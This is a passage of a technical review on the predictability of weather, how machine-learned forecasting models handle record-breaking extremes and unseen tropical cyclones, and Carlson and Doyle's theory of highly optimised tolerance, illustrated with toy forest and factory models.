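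Later estimates are somewhat longer. According to Vonich and Hakim, one study found that forecasts in the middle latitudes would stay skilful for about 15 days if starting errors were ten times smaller than today's. Other researchers ran pairs of detailed simulations from almost identical starting states. The two simulations in each pair took about 17 days to diverge fully in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

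Better data can considerably improve forecasts that are still far from the intrinsic limit. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined simulations of two winter storms and found that the starting errors were largest at the longest wavelengths. They suggest that errors in the large patterns, not just errors that spread up from the smallest scales, may often limit regional forecasts. If so, better measurements of the large patterns would help, whether or not Lorenz was right about the ultimate limit.

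Lorenz's limit also applies only to the day-to-day sequence of weather. He thought it might still be possible to predict whether next winter will be colder than normal, because sea-surface temperatures change slowly and affect the weather above them.

### Hindcasts that stay accurate for a month

Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week figure with GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind trained on past weather. They asked whether any starting state would let GraphCast reproduce the weather that followed. They first ran it from a state in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, and compared each six-hour step with what had happened. Then they calculated how each number in the starting state had affected the total error, changed all the numbers slightly to reduce that error, and ran the model again. They repeated this up to 100 times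 for the first two days of weather, then lengthened the period by three days at a time.

They did this for 732 starting times in 2020, fitting each to the following 14 days. At day ten, the squared error was on average 86% lower than in ordinary GraphCast runs, and at least 77% lower in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they used more precise arithmetic and fitted 32 days. These runs had statistically significant skill to 33 days. The correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal weather stayed above 0.6, the usual standard for a useful forecast, for 27.5 days. The adjustments were no larger than the errors forecasters typically make in estimating the state of the atmosphere.

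These runs are *hindcasts*, meaning forecasts for dates in the past. Researchers usually make a hindcast with only the information available at the time, but Vonich and Hakim needed the weather from the rest of January to find the best starting state for 1 January. They say that finding such states in real time remains an open problem.

The 33 days also extend only one day past the period used to fit the starting states. The runs fitted to 14 days are a better test, because the weather after day 14 was not used in the fitting. Their errors stayed below those of the ordinary runs until about day 30. But a forecaster who had waited 14 days to collect the data for fitting could start a new forecast from day 14.

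The hindcasts could still be evidence about the intrinsic limit. Vonich and Hakim argue that if some starting state leads to an accurate forecast of the real atmosphere a month later, then large weather patterns must be predictable at least that far ahead. Small-scale errors might affect these patterns only weakly.

Because tiny changes at the start have large effects later, a long search may find a starting state that leads a flawed model to the right forecast for the wrong reasons. To test this, Vonich and Hakim gave the states they had adjusted for GraphCast to Pangu-Weather, a learned model with a different design. At day four the adjustments cut GraphCast's error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%, and some of the Pangu-Weather forecasts got worse.

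The test put Pangu-Weather at a disadvantage because it could use only one of the two moments that make up a GraphCast starting state. The adjustments also make some physical sense. On average they strengthen the circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and weather-balloon data suggest that ERA5 underestimates part of this flow. Vonich and Hakim conclude that the adjustments partly correct the starting state and partly compensate for GraphCast's own faults. This conclusion is reasonable, but it does not settle the question of an intrinsic limit on forecasts.

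### The error growth that learned models miss

The version of GraphCast in these experiments divides the globe into cells about 110 kilometres across at the equator. These cells are too large to represent a thunderstorm, so a search inside such a model cannot show how much thunderstorms disturb larger-scale weather.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, tested several learned models for the butterfly effect. They started sets of forecasts from almost identical states and varied the size of the initial differences by a factor of up to 1,000. In physics-based models, the smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, so shrinking them further added little forecast time. In the learned models, large and small differences grew at the same exponential rate, as in the two-day doubling example. The learned models are chaotic,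 but they lack the rapid growth of small differences that causes Lorenz's finite limit.

Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, looked for the same effect in four newer models that produce probabilistic forecasts: NeuralGCM-ENS, FourCastNet 3, AIFS-ENS and GenCast. They compared 50 simulated futures from each with a physics-based ensemble from the European forecasting centre. In all four, the differences between futures spread towards larger scales, and at large scales they grew at about the same rate as in the physics-based ensemble. But the models were poor at reproducing the fast early growth at small scales.

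This broadly agrees with Hassanzadeh and colleagues, but the evidence is more limited than it sounds. At wavelengths of about 400 kilometres, the differences in three of the four models started near their maximum, so they had little room to grow. Only NeuralGCM-ENS clearly failed. Its differences started more than ten times too small and shrank before levelling off. Chen and colleagues also used only one starting date, in June 2021.

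The two papers differ more on the cause. Chen and colleagues suspect that it lies in how NeuralGCM-ENS adds random noise and filters out fine detail, and they call for stronger physical constraints in future models. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing growth to *coarse-graining* of the training data, which removes small, fast features or leaves out some variables. A typical learned model is trained on snapshots of the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours apart, which miss much of what happens in a thundercloud.

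### Does more detailed data help?

To test their explanation, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used Lorenz 96, a set of equations that imitates some features of the atmosphere, because they could observe the whole system. It has 8 slow variables, which stand for large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones, which stand for small features. They trained neural networks of the same design, some on only the slow variables and others on all 264. The interval between observations was one, five or ten steps of the program that solves the equations.

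The networks given all the variables at the finest time step behaved most like the true system, including its fast error growth. But they forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than the networks given only the slow variables at the coarsest time step. The measured growth rates help explain the gap. By the usual convention that one time unit in Lorenz 96 equals five days, very small errors doubled about every 4 hours in the true system, every 3 hours in the network with all the data, and every 30 hours in the network with coarse data.

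On the authors' reading, a network trained on coarse data learns the *average* effect of the fast variables on the slow ones. It does not have to track each fast variable, so it avoids the errors that tracking them would bring in. This could also help explain why learned weather models work at all. One earlier estimate held that forecasting from records would take about 10³⁰ years of data, and these models use about 40. (That estimate also assumed a cruder method, which looks for a past day that closely resembles today.)

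They found further support by training models to predict earlier weather from later weather. Solving the physical equations backwards fails almost at once because friction and mixing damp small errors going forwards but amplify them in reverse. A model trained on coarse ERA5 data nevertheless predicted the past with skill for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the future. In Lorenz 96, backward prediction worked with coarse data but failed with complete data.

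For real weather, they used the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which advance the forecast by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. As the step shrank from 24 hours to 1, error growth became more like the butterfly effect, and the time over which forecasts stayed skilful fell from 9.3 days to 2.0.

Other causes probably contributed to that fall. Each step adds some error, and the one-hour version needs 48 steps to reach day two, while the 24-hour version needs only nine steps to reach day nine. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also report that the one-hour version can behave unphysically near the poles and produces more small-scale variation than the atmosphere allows. They call the growth "butterfly-like" and do not claim that it is the real butterfly effect.

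The Lorenz 96 result needs similar caution, because the network with all 264 variables must have done worse partly because of a poorer fit. At the finest time step, its error on the slow variables was already nearly seven times as large after a single step, before chaos had time to amplify errors. One possible reason for the poorer fit is that 256 of the 264 variables it learned to predict were fast, so its training put little weight on the slow ones.

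In principle, extra measurements cannot increase the noise given the measurements, because an ideal forecaster could ignore any that did not help. A real network has to learn which to ignore and may do so badly. The experiments are good evidence that more detailed data does not always improve a forecast in practice, but they do not show that the detail itself is harmful. A fairer test would give a network all 264 variables and train it to predict only the slow ones.

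Hassanzadeh and colleagues think coarse data helps models predict large weather patterns days ahead but makes it harder for them to represent the physics of the atmosphere. They ask whether this missing physics partly explains why learned models struggle with record-breaking weather.

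## Can a learned forecaster anticipate an event beyond its records?

A physics-based weather model solves the same equations for a record storm as for an ordinary one. A learned model depends on its training data, which contain few of the strongest storms. It might still be able to forecast a record storm if training on weaker ones gave it a good approximation of how wind, pressure and moisture affect each other.

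Researchers cannot test a model on an event that has never happened. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) simulated this problem by removing strong tropical cyclones from the training data for FourCastNet, a learned weather model from Nvidia. Tropical cyclones are called hurricanes in the Atlantic and typhoons in the western Pacific, and forecasters rank them from Category 1 to Category 5.

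### Training without the strongest storms

The lower the air pressure at the centre of a cyclone, the stronger the storm. In the ERA5 reconstruction of past weather, a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) in the tropics roughly marks a storm of Category 3 or above, and below 970 hPa marks Category 5. Sun and colleagues made five training sets from 1979 to 2015 data and trained five networks on each. They tested the 25 networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

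| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, all strong storms kept | About as good |
| Category 3–5 storms removed everywhere | Storms stop strengthening too early, or weaken |
| Category 3–5 storms removed from the western Pacific only | Storms there strengthen, often to Category 5, but less accurately than with full data |
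| Category 3–5 storms removed from the North Atlantic only | The same result for Atlantic storms |

Hurricane Lee, one of the test storms, strengthened by 140 kilometres an hour within a day in 2023. The networks trained on the full data forecast this about a day late, and almost all of their runs passed the Category 5 threshold. In every run of the networks trained without strong storms, Lee weakened, then slowly recovered, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster relying on these networks would have expected a Category 3 storm and had no sign that the forecast was wrong.

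The same thing happened across the 20 storms. If a forecast began while the storm was weak, these networks followed its growth for about a day, but the predicted growth then slowed sharply near 988 hPa, the limit of their training data. If the forecast began after the storm had passed that limit, they predicted that the storm would weaken.

These networks still predicted global weather, cyclone paths and the strength of Category 1 and 2 storms about as well as the networks trained on the full data. Good average scores are therefore poor evidence that a model can handle a storm stronger than any in its training data. The smaller dataset does not explain the failure, because removing a random quarter of the data did not make the forecasts worse.

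The training data for these networks included many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but those examples did not help the networks forecast tropical cyclones, which work differently. Tropical cyclones get their energy from the heat released when water vapor condenses in rising air, and their winds strengthen as the pressure falls. Storms in the middle latitudes get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, and often combine low pressure with modest winds.

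Examples of strong storms from another ocean did help. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms in only one ocean basin from the training data, the networks forecast strengthening for every test storm in that basin. For 3 of the 13 test storms in the western Pacific, they did about as well as the networks trained on the full data. The networks could instead have learned separate rules for each ocean, since their inputs contain information about location.

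In an article for applied mathematicians, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether adding physical constraints would improve extrapolation. Their results give only limited support for this idea. In a real cyclone, the force from the pressure difference nearly balances the forces due to rotation. The failed forecasts broke this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre, but so did forecasts from the networks trained on the full data, which predicted Category 5 pressures fairly well. The broken balance therefore cannot fully explain the failure.

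### A record storm in Dubai

In April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai, killed five people and caused about $3 billion in insured losses. An average of 60 millimetres of rain fell in 12 hours over a box 100 kilometres on each side. The highest figure for that box between 1979 and 2020 was 33 millimetres. Two learned models, GraphCast and the European forecasting centre's AIFS, still predicted a peak of more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. A third, FuXi, got the timing right but predicted a peak below 33 millimetres.

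Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) propose in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* that GraphCast and AIFS forecast the Dubai rain by *translocation* rather than by extrapolating from lighter rain around Dubai. Translocation means using what a model learned from events in one place to forecast a similar event in another. The Dubai rain came from a type of storm common in the middle latitudes, and the training data contained many such storms between 20 and 50 degrees north with as much rain or more. The wind and the humidity around Dubai were each within the local range. Only their combination, which carried an unprecedented amount of moisture north, was new to the area, and it had occurred elsewhere.

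A *regional* gray swan is an event that is new to one place but has counterparts at least as strong elsewhere in the training data. A *global* gray swan is stronger than any similar event anywhere in the data. For the FourCastNet networks, a Category 5 typhoon was a regional gray swan if the training data lacked strong storms only in the western Pacific, and a global one if the data lacked them everywhere.

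The evidence for translocation is weaker for the Dubai storm than in the cyclone experiment. Retraining GraphCast or AIFS without the similar storms from other regions would have been a direct test, but it would have taken too much compute. Sun and colleagues instead traced which areas of the input map influenced the rain forecast for Dubai, and trained an existing model further on altered data. They found support for translocation and no evidence of extrapolation. The models also did poorly on events in the extreme tail of the global distribution, even though these were not new. The European centre's physics-based model also forecast the Dubai storm accurately, so the case does not show that learned models have an advantage.

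### Why a forecast of the average misses records

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) examined forecasts of record heat, cold and wind around the world. They compared learned models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, with HRES, a single high-resolution forecast from the European centre's physics-based model. HRES consistently did better. The learned models underestimated how often records fell and by how much, and their errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin. Zhang and colleagues concluded that learned models have a structural weakness in extrapolation.

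Several preprints from October 2026 dispute this conclusion, mainly on the grounds that the two kinds of forecast represent different things. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, the same measurements are compatible with many futures. Training a network to minimise squared error pushes its forecast towards the average of those futures. HRES instead calculates one possible future, which may turn out too hot or too cold.

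Suppose a town's July record is 40°C, and ten July days look identical when the forecast is made. Nine of them reach 38°C and one reaches 42°C. The single forecast that minimizes squared error across the ten days is their average, 38.4°C. A forecaster that gives this value every time never predicts a record, and is 3.6°C too low on the day that reaches 42°C.

A second forecaster predicts 42°C every day. Over the ten days, the average squared error is 1.44 for the first forecaster and 14.4 for the second. But on the record day alone, it is 12.96 for the first and zero for the second. Anyone who scored only the record day would choose the second forecaster, who raised nine false alarms. Statisticians call this problem the *forecaster's dilemma*.

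The shortfall also grows with the size of the record, even for an ideal forecast. If temperatures on such days followed a normal curve with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 1.5°C, a forecast of 38°C would be too low by an average of 2.7°C on days above 40°C and 4.5°C on days above 42°C. So the growing errors that Zhang and colleagues found are not by themselves evidence that the models cannot extrapolate.

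Zhang also co-authored one of the replies, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared HRES with three learned models on weather records in 2022. HRES missed 47% of heat records, while GraphCast missed 70%. But 65% of the heat records that HRES predicted did not occur, compared with 50% for GraphCast. HRES predicted about three heat records for every two that occurred, and GraphCast about three for every five.

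HRES did best when only observed records were scored. The learned models did better at longer lead times on a score that also counts false alarms. That score isn't neutral either, because it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of error does to the user. An emergency service might reasonably prefer HRES to a forecast of the average if missed heatwaves are far more harmful to it than false alarms.

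Another way to compare the models is to convert each model's single-value forecasts into probability forecasts with the same statistical method. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, did this with forecasts for 2020 and found that GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative about extremes in most settings. They fitted the conversion to the same observations they used for scoring, so the result shows how much information the forecasts contained, which may be more than a forecaster could have extracted at the time.

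### Ensembles and record heat

Models that produce probabilistic forecasts can be tested more directly with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and both misses and false alarms raise the score. In the ten-day example, a third forecaster that gave a 10% chance of a record each day would score 0.09. Always ruling out a record scores 0.10, and always predicting one scores 0.90.

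Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, used this kind of score to compare ensemble forecasts of heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. Three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2, a learned model, had a Brier score for record heat 24% lower than that of the European centre's physics-based ensemble.

They also counted how often a record was a surprise in the technical sense, meaning that it lay above every member of an ensemble. This happened for 39–45% of records with the physics-based ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecast was, and 9–17% with WeatherNext 2. On 19 July 2022, London was hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble had predicted 12 hours earlier. The learned ensembles had given substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred.

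Even a perfectly calibrated ensemble would miss some records. If it had 50 members, about one observation in 51 would be higher than all of them, and those observations are more likely than most to be records. WeatherNext 2 had a small advantage in this count because it had 64 members, while the physics-based ensemble had 50.

A standard statistical correction can also close most of the gap without a learned weather model. Wessel and colleagues applied one to the physics-based ensemble, fitting it to the ensemble's forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The share of records that exceeded every member's forecast dropped to 9–16%, about the same as for WeatherNext 2. So the original ensemble's misses came largely from a range that was too narrow or too low, a calibration error that past forecasts can reveal. However, the corrected ensemble predicted about 40% more records than occurred, and its Brier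 score for records was only 14% better than the original's.

Other learned ensembles also did well on heat. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four of them, including WeatherNext 2, at the old record and at thresholds increasingly far beyond it. They used a version of a standard probability score that counts only the part of the forecast beyond the threshold. Two days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physics-based one at the old record and 55–62% better at two standard deviations beyond it. The standard deviation here measures how much the monthly maximum varied between years.

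The learned models gained a lot by raising fewer false alarms, so their growing advantage does not mean that they get better as the heat becomes more extreme. The physics-based ensemble predicted heat beyond the furthest threshold about eight times as often as it occurred. At the old record, 99% of WeatherNext 2's advantage came from cases in which no record fell. Avoiding false alarms is part of forecasting, but it is different from giving better warnings before a record. The furthest threshold also had only 28 observed cases, some of which may belong to the same heatwave.

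The results for wind were weaker. In forecasts two days ahead, with the old record as the threshold, three of the four learned ensembles beat the physics-based one by 16–19%, but GenCast-mini, a small version of the GenCast model, was 29% worse. In forecasts ten days ahead, with the threshold two standard deviations beyond the record, WeatherNext 2 and another learned model, U-Cast, were both about 5% worse than the physics-based ensemble. WeatherNext 2 predicted winds that strong more than five times as often as they occurred. Only ArchesWeatherGen beat the physics-based ensemble at every threshold and lead time.

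### How strong is the evidence on records?

Researchers usually check forecasts against a reconstruction of the weather on a grid, and reconstructions can differ on whether a record was broken. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 and 795,818 in the European centre's operational analysis, where a case is one grid cell at one time. Only 317,268 cases appeared in both.

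The choice of reconstruction affects which model looks better. Wessel and colleagues used the operational analysis for their main results, and Google had adjusted WeatherNext 2 to the same kind of data. When Wessel and colleagues switched to ERA5, WeatherNext 2 lost much of its advantage, and at some times of day it was worse than the physics-based ensemble at predicting whether a record would be broken. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison of HRES with single-valued learned forecasts for 2020 and found that the rankings for record temperatures reversed when they changed the reference. For record winds, HRES had smaller errors with either reference, although this comparison still includes only cases in which a record was broken.

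Weather stations offer a more independent check. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2 again beat the physics-based ensemble, with a Brier score for records 10% lower at 72 hours and 19% lower at 84 hours. But 50–52% of station records exceeded every forecast in the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based one. A thermometer measures one spot, while a grid cell covers hundreds of square kilometres, which may explain part of the increase from 9–17%.

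The two ensemble studies are preprints and rely mainly on 2022, so a few large heatwaves could account for many of the records. Another limitation is that a *local* record may resemble conditions common elsewhere in the training data. For example, 40°C was extraordinary in London but is familiar in southern Spain. Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the atmosphere can be in an unfamiliar state without breaking any record.

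Tests of local records therefore mostly concern regional gray swans. These tests and the Dubai case make it hard to argue that learned models generally fail beyond the local record, at least for heat, but they do not overturn the FourCastNet result. The objection about averages cannot explain FourCastNet's failure, because Sun and colleagues trained the successful and unsuccessful networks in the same way and changed only the data. To test whether newer probabilistic models could do better, researchers would have to repeat the experiment by training one without strong storms.

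### Cyclone forecasts in research and in use

Large-scale winds steer a cyclone, and such winds are common in the training data, so learned models are usually better at predicting a storm's path than its strength. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found this with 178 cyclones in two groups. In the 2025 group, WeatherNext 2 gave a higher probability to the storm's actual position than the physics-based ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score. The model still predicted peak winds that were too weak, and its ensemble spread was poorly calibrated.

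The comparison of paths counted only the ensemble members in which the storm appeared. It also covered only storms that reached hurricane strength, so predicting cyclones that never formed could not lower a model's score.

The weak winds may come partly from the training data. WeatherNext 2 was trained first on ERA5, which underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, and later on the operational analysis. Chalumeau and colleagues found that its storm strengths remained closer to those in ERA5, but that wind and pressure were related nearly as strongly in its forecasts as in the operational analysis. The model seems to have learned much about how cyclones behave but to make them too weak. More years of the same data would probably not correct that, because the recorded winds would still be too low.

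Google DeepMind addressed the problem by adding a different kind of data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which trains on global weather data and a database of nearly 5,000 storms. The database, which experts compiled from observations, records each storm's position, maximum wind and size. It takes up about 10 megabytes, compared with 20 terabytes for the global weather data. In the terms used earlier for survey data, the database adds columns as well as rows, because the coarse weather maps do not contain a storm's true peak wind.

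For each test year, the team retrained the model on data up to the end of the previous year. Its five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by an average of 230 kilometres in 2023 and 2024, compared with 370 for the physics-based ensemble. Its error in forecasting maximum wind three days ahead was about 7 kilometres an hour smaller than that of HAFS, a specialised high-resolution model run by the US weather agency NOAA.

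It also improved forecasts of rapid intensification, the sudden strengthening seen in Hurricane Lee. The team measured these with the *critical success index*:

correct warnings ÷ (correct warnings + misses + false alarms).

The index rose from just below 0.3 for the leading models to 0.5. That is a large improvement, but at 0.5 the combined number of misses and false alarms still equals the number of correct warnings.

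The model has run live since June 2025. During that year's Atlantic season, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center received its experimental forecasts and began to use them in their official ones. Most of the research team works at Google, though some members are from the Hurricane Center and the UK Met Office, so an independent evaluation would help. The Center already averages several models to guide its forecasts. According to Alet and colleagues, adding WeatherNext Cyclones to that average would have cut errors in predicting a storm's path by 28% and its strength by 6%. At long lead times, the existing average predicted strength better than the new model did alone, so physics-based models still add useful information.

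Because the model is fast, it can also produce 1,000 simulated futures, or ensemble members, instead of the usual 50. This matters when protection costs far less than the loss it prevents. If it costs a thousandth of the loss, it is worth paying for whenever the chance of damaging wind is above 0.1%. With 50 members, the smallest probability above zero is 2%, so the ensemble cannot represent such a risk accurately. Alet and colleagues found that, for users with these costs, a 1,000-member forecast seven days ahead was more valuable than a 50-member forecast five days ahead.

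More ensemble members help only if the model can generate the event. Sun and colleagues used the networks trained without strong storms to make 5,100 forecasts of the 20 Category 5 storms, starting while the storms were still weak. No forecast reached the lowest pressure observed. A few fell to 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

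## Does optimising for expected conditions make a system fragile?

A forecaster can give a rare event the right probability, and the event may still do great damage because somebody decided it was too unlikely to spend much on preparing for it. Carlson and Doyle's theory of highly optimised tolerance concerns such decisions. It holds that tuning a system to expected disturbances makes it fragile to others.

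### A forest with firebreaks

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle illustrate the theory with a toy forest on a 32-by-32 grid, where each square holds a tree or is empty. One spark lands on the grid. If it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring squares. The *yield* is the share of squares that still hold trees afterwards, averaged over all the places the spark could land.

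If a forester plants trees at random, the yield at first rises with the number of trees because fires stay small. On a large grid, a connected cluster of trees spans the forest once planting reaches the critical density, at which about 59% of the squares are full. Above that density, a single spark can burn much of the forest, and planting more trees lowers the yield.

A forester who knows where sparks are likely to land can do much better. Carlson and Doyle started with an empty grid and added one tree at a time, always on the square that gave the highest expected yield. Lines of empty squares formed firebreaks, and the yield passed 0.9. The firebreaks enclosed small patches of trees where sparks were common and large patches where they were rare. Even small amounts of design had a marked effect, according to the version of *Highly Optimized Tolerance* published in 2000.

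The tuned forest has two weaknesses. If a tree grows in a firebreak, fire can spread through it to the next patch. And if sparks start to fall evenly across the grid, each patch's chance of burning becomes proportional to its size. A randomly planted forest has neither weakness, since small changes to it make little difference and its losses don't depend on where sparks tend to land. But its yield cannot get much above 0.59. Carlson and Doyle don't report the tuned forest's yield under evenly spread sparks, so their model shows that the tuned forest is more sensitive than the random one, but not that it would yield less.

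They also describe the model as "at best remotely connected with forest management". It is meant to isolate a mechanism, and a version without a map makes the mechanism easier to calculate.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, analyse a model in which a designer lists the possible events, gives each a probability *p*, and divides a fixed stock of resources among them. The more an event receives, the less damage it does. In a strip of forest of fixed length, for instance, twice as many evenly spaced firebreaks make the patches about half as long. The loss from an event that receives a share *r* is therefore roughly 1/*r*. (Manning and colleagues use 1/*r* − 1, which leads to the same division.)

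The designer must minimise the sum of *p*/*r* over all events while keeping the sum of the shares equal to 1. Increasing an event's share reduces its expected loss at the rate *p*/*r*². At the best division this rate is the same for every event, because otherwise the designer could reduce the total expected loss by moving resources from one event to another. So *r*² is proportional to *p*, and each share is proportional to the square root of the event's probability.

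Suppose a factory expects one mishap a year. It will be a jammed conveyor belt with probability 0.90, a power cut with probability 0.09 or a flood with probability 0.01. The square roots are about 0.949, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 1.349. Dividing each by the total gives shares of about 0.70 for jams, 0.22 for power cuts and 0.07 for floods. The losses are then 1.42 from a jam, 4.5 from a power cut and 13.5 from a flood, and the expected loss is

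0.90 × 1.42 + 0.09 × 4.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 ≈ 1.82.

With equal shares, every mishap would cost 3, so the expected loss would be 3.

Suppose the manager had the probabilities of jams and floods the wrong way round. The optimised factory then loses 13.5 in nine cases out of ten, and its expected loss rises to about 12.6, while the factory with equal shares still loses 3.

A complete swap is an extreme error, though. If the manager has underestimated floods and overestimated jams, each percentage point of error adds only about 0.12 to the expected loss. Equal shares would be better only if the true chance of a flood were above about 11%, eleven times the estimate. The optimised factory is therefore not brittle to errors in its probabilities, since only large errors add much to its expected loss.

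Equal shares also protect the factory only against mishaps on the list. If the manager never thought of a strike, neither design includes anything for one.

### Two explanations of large failures

In the optimised factory, an event's loss is proportional to 1/√*p*, so an event that causes ten times the loss is a hundred times rarer. Statisticians call this kind of relation a *power law*. Large events are rare under a power law, but far more common than under a bell curve. Researchers have reported power laws for the sizes of wildfires, power cuts and many other events.

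The physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld had already proposed an explanation for such patterns in 1987, which they called *self-organised criticality*. Their standard example is a pile of sand onto which grains fall one at a time. The slope steepens until slides of every size occur, and then stays near that critical steepness without anyone adjusting it. In the forest version, the density of trees settles near its critical value, and the layout stays essentially random.

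Both theories produce power laws, but from different causes. In a self-organised forest, large fires come from the internal dynamics, and the pattern of sparks doesn't affect their size. In a tuned forest, they result from where the designer put the firebreaks. Power laws appear in a tuned forest over a range of densities, including some well above the critical density. The difference matters in practice because only the tuned forest has a design that can be corrected, by moving the firebreaks.

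*Highly Optimized Tolerance* suggests telling the two apart by making a small change and seeing whether the system's behaviour changes radically. Water in a straight, smooth pipe can flow without turbulence at Reynolds numbers (a measure that rises with speed) of up to 100,000, while in a rough, twisting pipe turbulence sets in below 1,000. The smooth pipe carries far more water under the same pressure, but slight roughness or vibration can disrupt its flow, so by this test it is a tuned system.

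The sizes of real fires provide weaker evidence. *Wildfires, complexity, and highly optimized tolerance* (2005) reports that historical fire records and a detailed fire simulation agree with the theory. However, the theory's predictions depend on which version is used. For a two-dimensional forest, the resource model predicts that fires at least ten times as large are about 3 times rarer, while a version that treats the forest as continuous predicts that they are about 32 times rarer. Manning and colleagues find that the resource model fits wildfire data well, and they attribute the difference between the two predictions to how densely the firebreaks are packed. Even a perfect fit would not show that optimisation had made anything fragile, and Carlson and Doyle call the power laws the least important of the features they describe.

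### Is the objective at fault?

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, argue that maximising average yield is a mistake even if the firebreaks have no gaps and sparks fall as expected, because the resulting layout still allows disastrous fires too often. They compare this to a well-known gambling problem. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and bets pay even money. Staking everything on heads at every toss maximises a gambler's expected wealth, which is about 6.2 times the starting sum after ten tosses, but leaves a 99.4% chance of being broke by then. Staking a fifth of their current money each time gives a lower expected wealth but never leads to ruin.

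Newman and colleagues replace the average yield with an average *utility*, a score that counts large losses more than in proportion to their size. If a fire burns a share *s* of the forest, its utility is

(1 − *s*)^*α* / *α*.

With *α* = 1, this means maximising the yield as before. Lower values make the forester more averse to risk. At *α* = −1, for example, a fire that burns 90% of the forest counts nine times as heavily as one that burns half of it, and losing the whole forest counts as infinitely bad.

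On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the mean yield was 0.904 for the plain optimum, 0.900 with *α* = −3 and 0.888 with *α* = −5. Although risk aversion lowered the yield slightly, very large fires became much rarer and total losses disappeared. Newman and colleagues conjectured that the risk-averse layout would also cope better with gaps in firebreaks and with a change in the pattern of sparks, because its largest patches are smaller. They did not test this, and they warned that risk aversion could reduce average performance more in other models, including the resource model.

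The factory example allows a small check on both points. A manager who minimises the expected *square* of the loss should make each share proportional to the cube root of the probability. Another manager might still minimise the expected loss itself but allow a 10% chance that the figures for jams and floods are swapped. A manager who wants to minimise the largest possible loss should choose equal shares.

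| What the manager minimises | Shares for jam, power cut, flood | Expected loss if the probabilities are right | Loss in a flood | Expected loss if jam and flood are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.70, 0.22, 0.07 | 1.82 | 13.5 | 12.6 |
| Expected squared loss | 0.59, 0.28, 0.13 | 1.92 | 7.6 | 7.1 |
| Expected loss, allowing a 10% chance of a swap | 0.59, 0.20, 0.21 | 2.02 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
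| Largest possible loss | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3.00 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Squaring the losses raises the expected loss in normal conditions by 6% and cuts the loss after a swap by more than 40%. This fits the conjecture of Newman and colleagues, though only in one invented example. Allowing for some doubt about the probabilities raises the expected loss in normal conditions by 11% and cuts the loss after a swap even further. All four managers optimise, and they differ only in their objectives and the probabilities they assume. The damage after a swap therefore depends on those choices rather than on optimisation itself.

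But none of the four managers can achieve both the lowest expected loss and the best protection against a mistake in the probabilities, because with a fixed budget, any extra spending on floods has to come from jams or power cuts. This supports a modest version of Carlson and Doyle's claim that robustness and fragility go together. They had also noted in their first paper that designers can make a system more robust to flaws or extra sparks by giving up some yield.

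A bad objective can also arise without anybody choosing it. In *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002) simulated a population of up to 1,000 small forests that reproduced with random mutations and competed for space. They ranked one type, the "hares", by how many trees survived a single spark in each generation, and the other, the "tortoises", by the average over every possible spark. Any forest whose yield fell below 0.4 died, but 50 places were always open to each type.

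The hares soon gave up firebreaks in the corner where sparks seldom fell. In quiet periods this gave them more trees than the tortoises, and they took nearly all the available space. When a spark landed in that corner, it killed all the hares except the protected ones, while the tortoises survived and briefly spread. The tortoises were at least as well optimised as the hares, but for the full range of sparks instead of the latest one. The spark probabilities never changed during the simulation, so it shows the danger of tuning a system to a short record. It doesn't test how well the tortoises would handle a new pattern of sparks.

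### Normal accidents and antifragility

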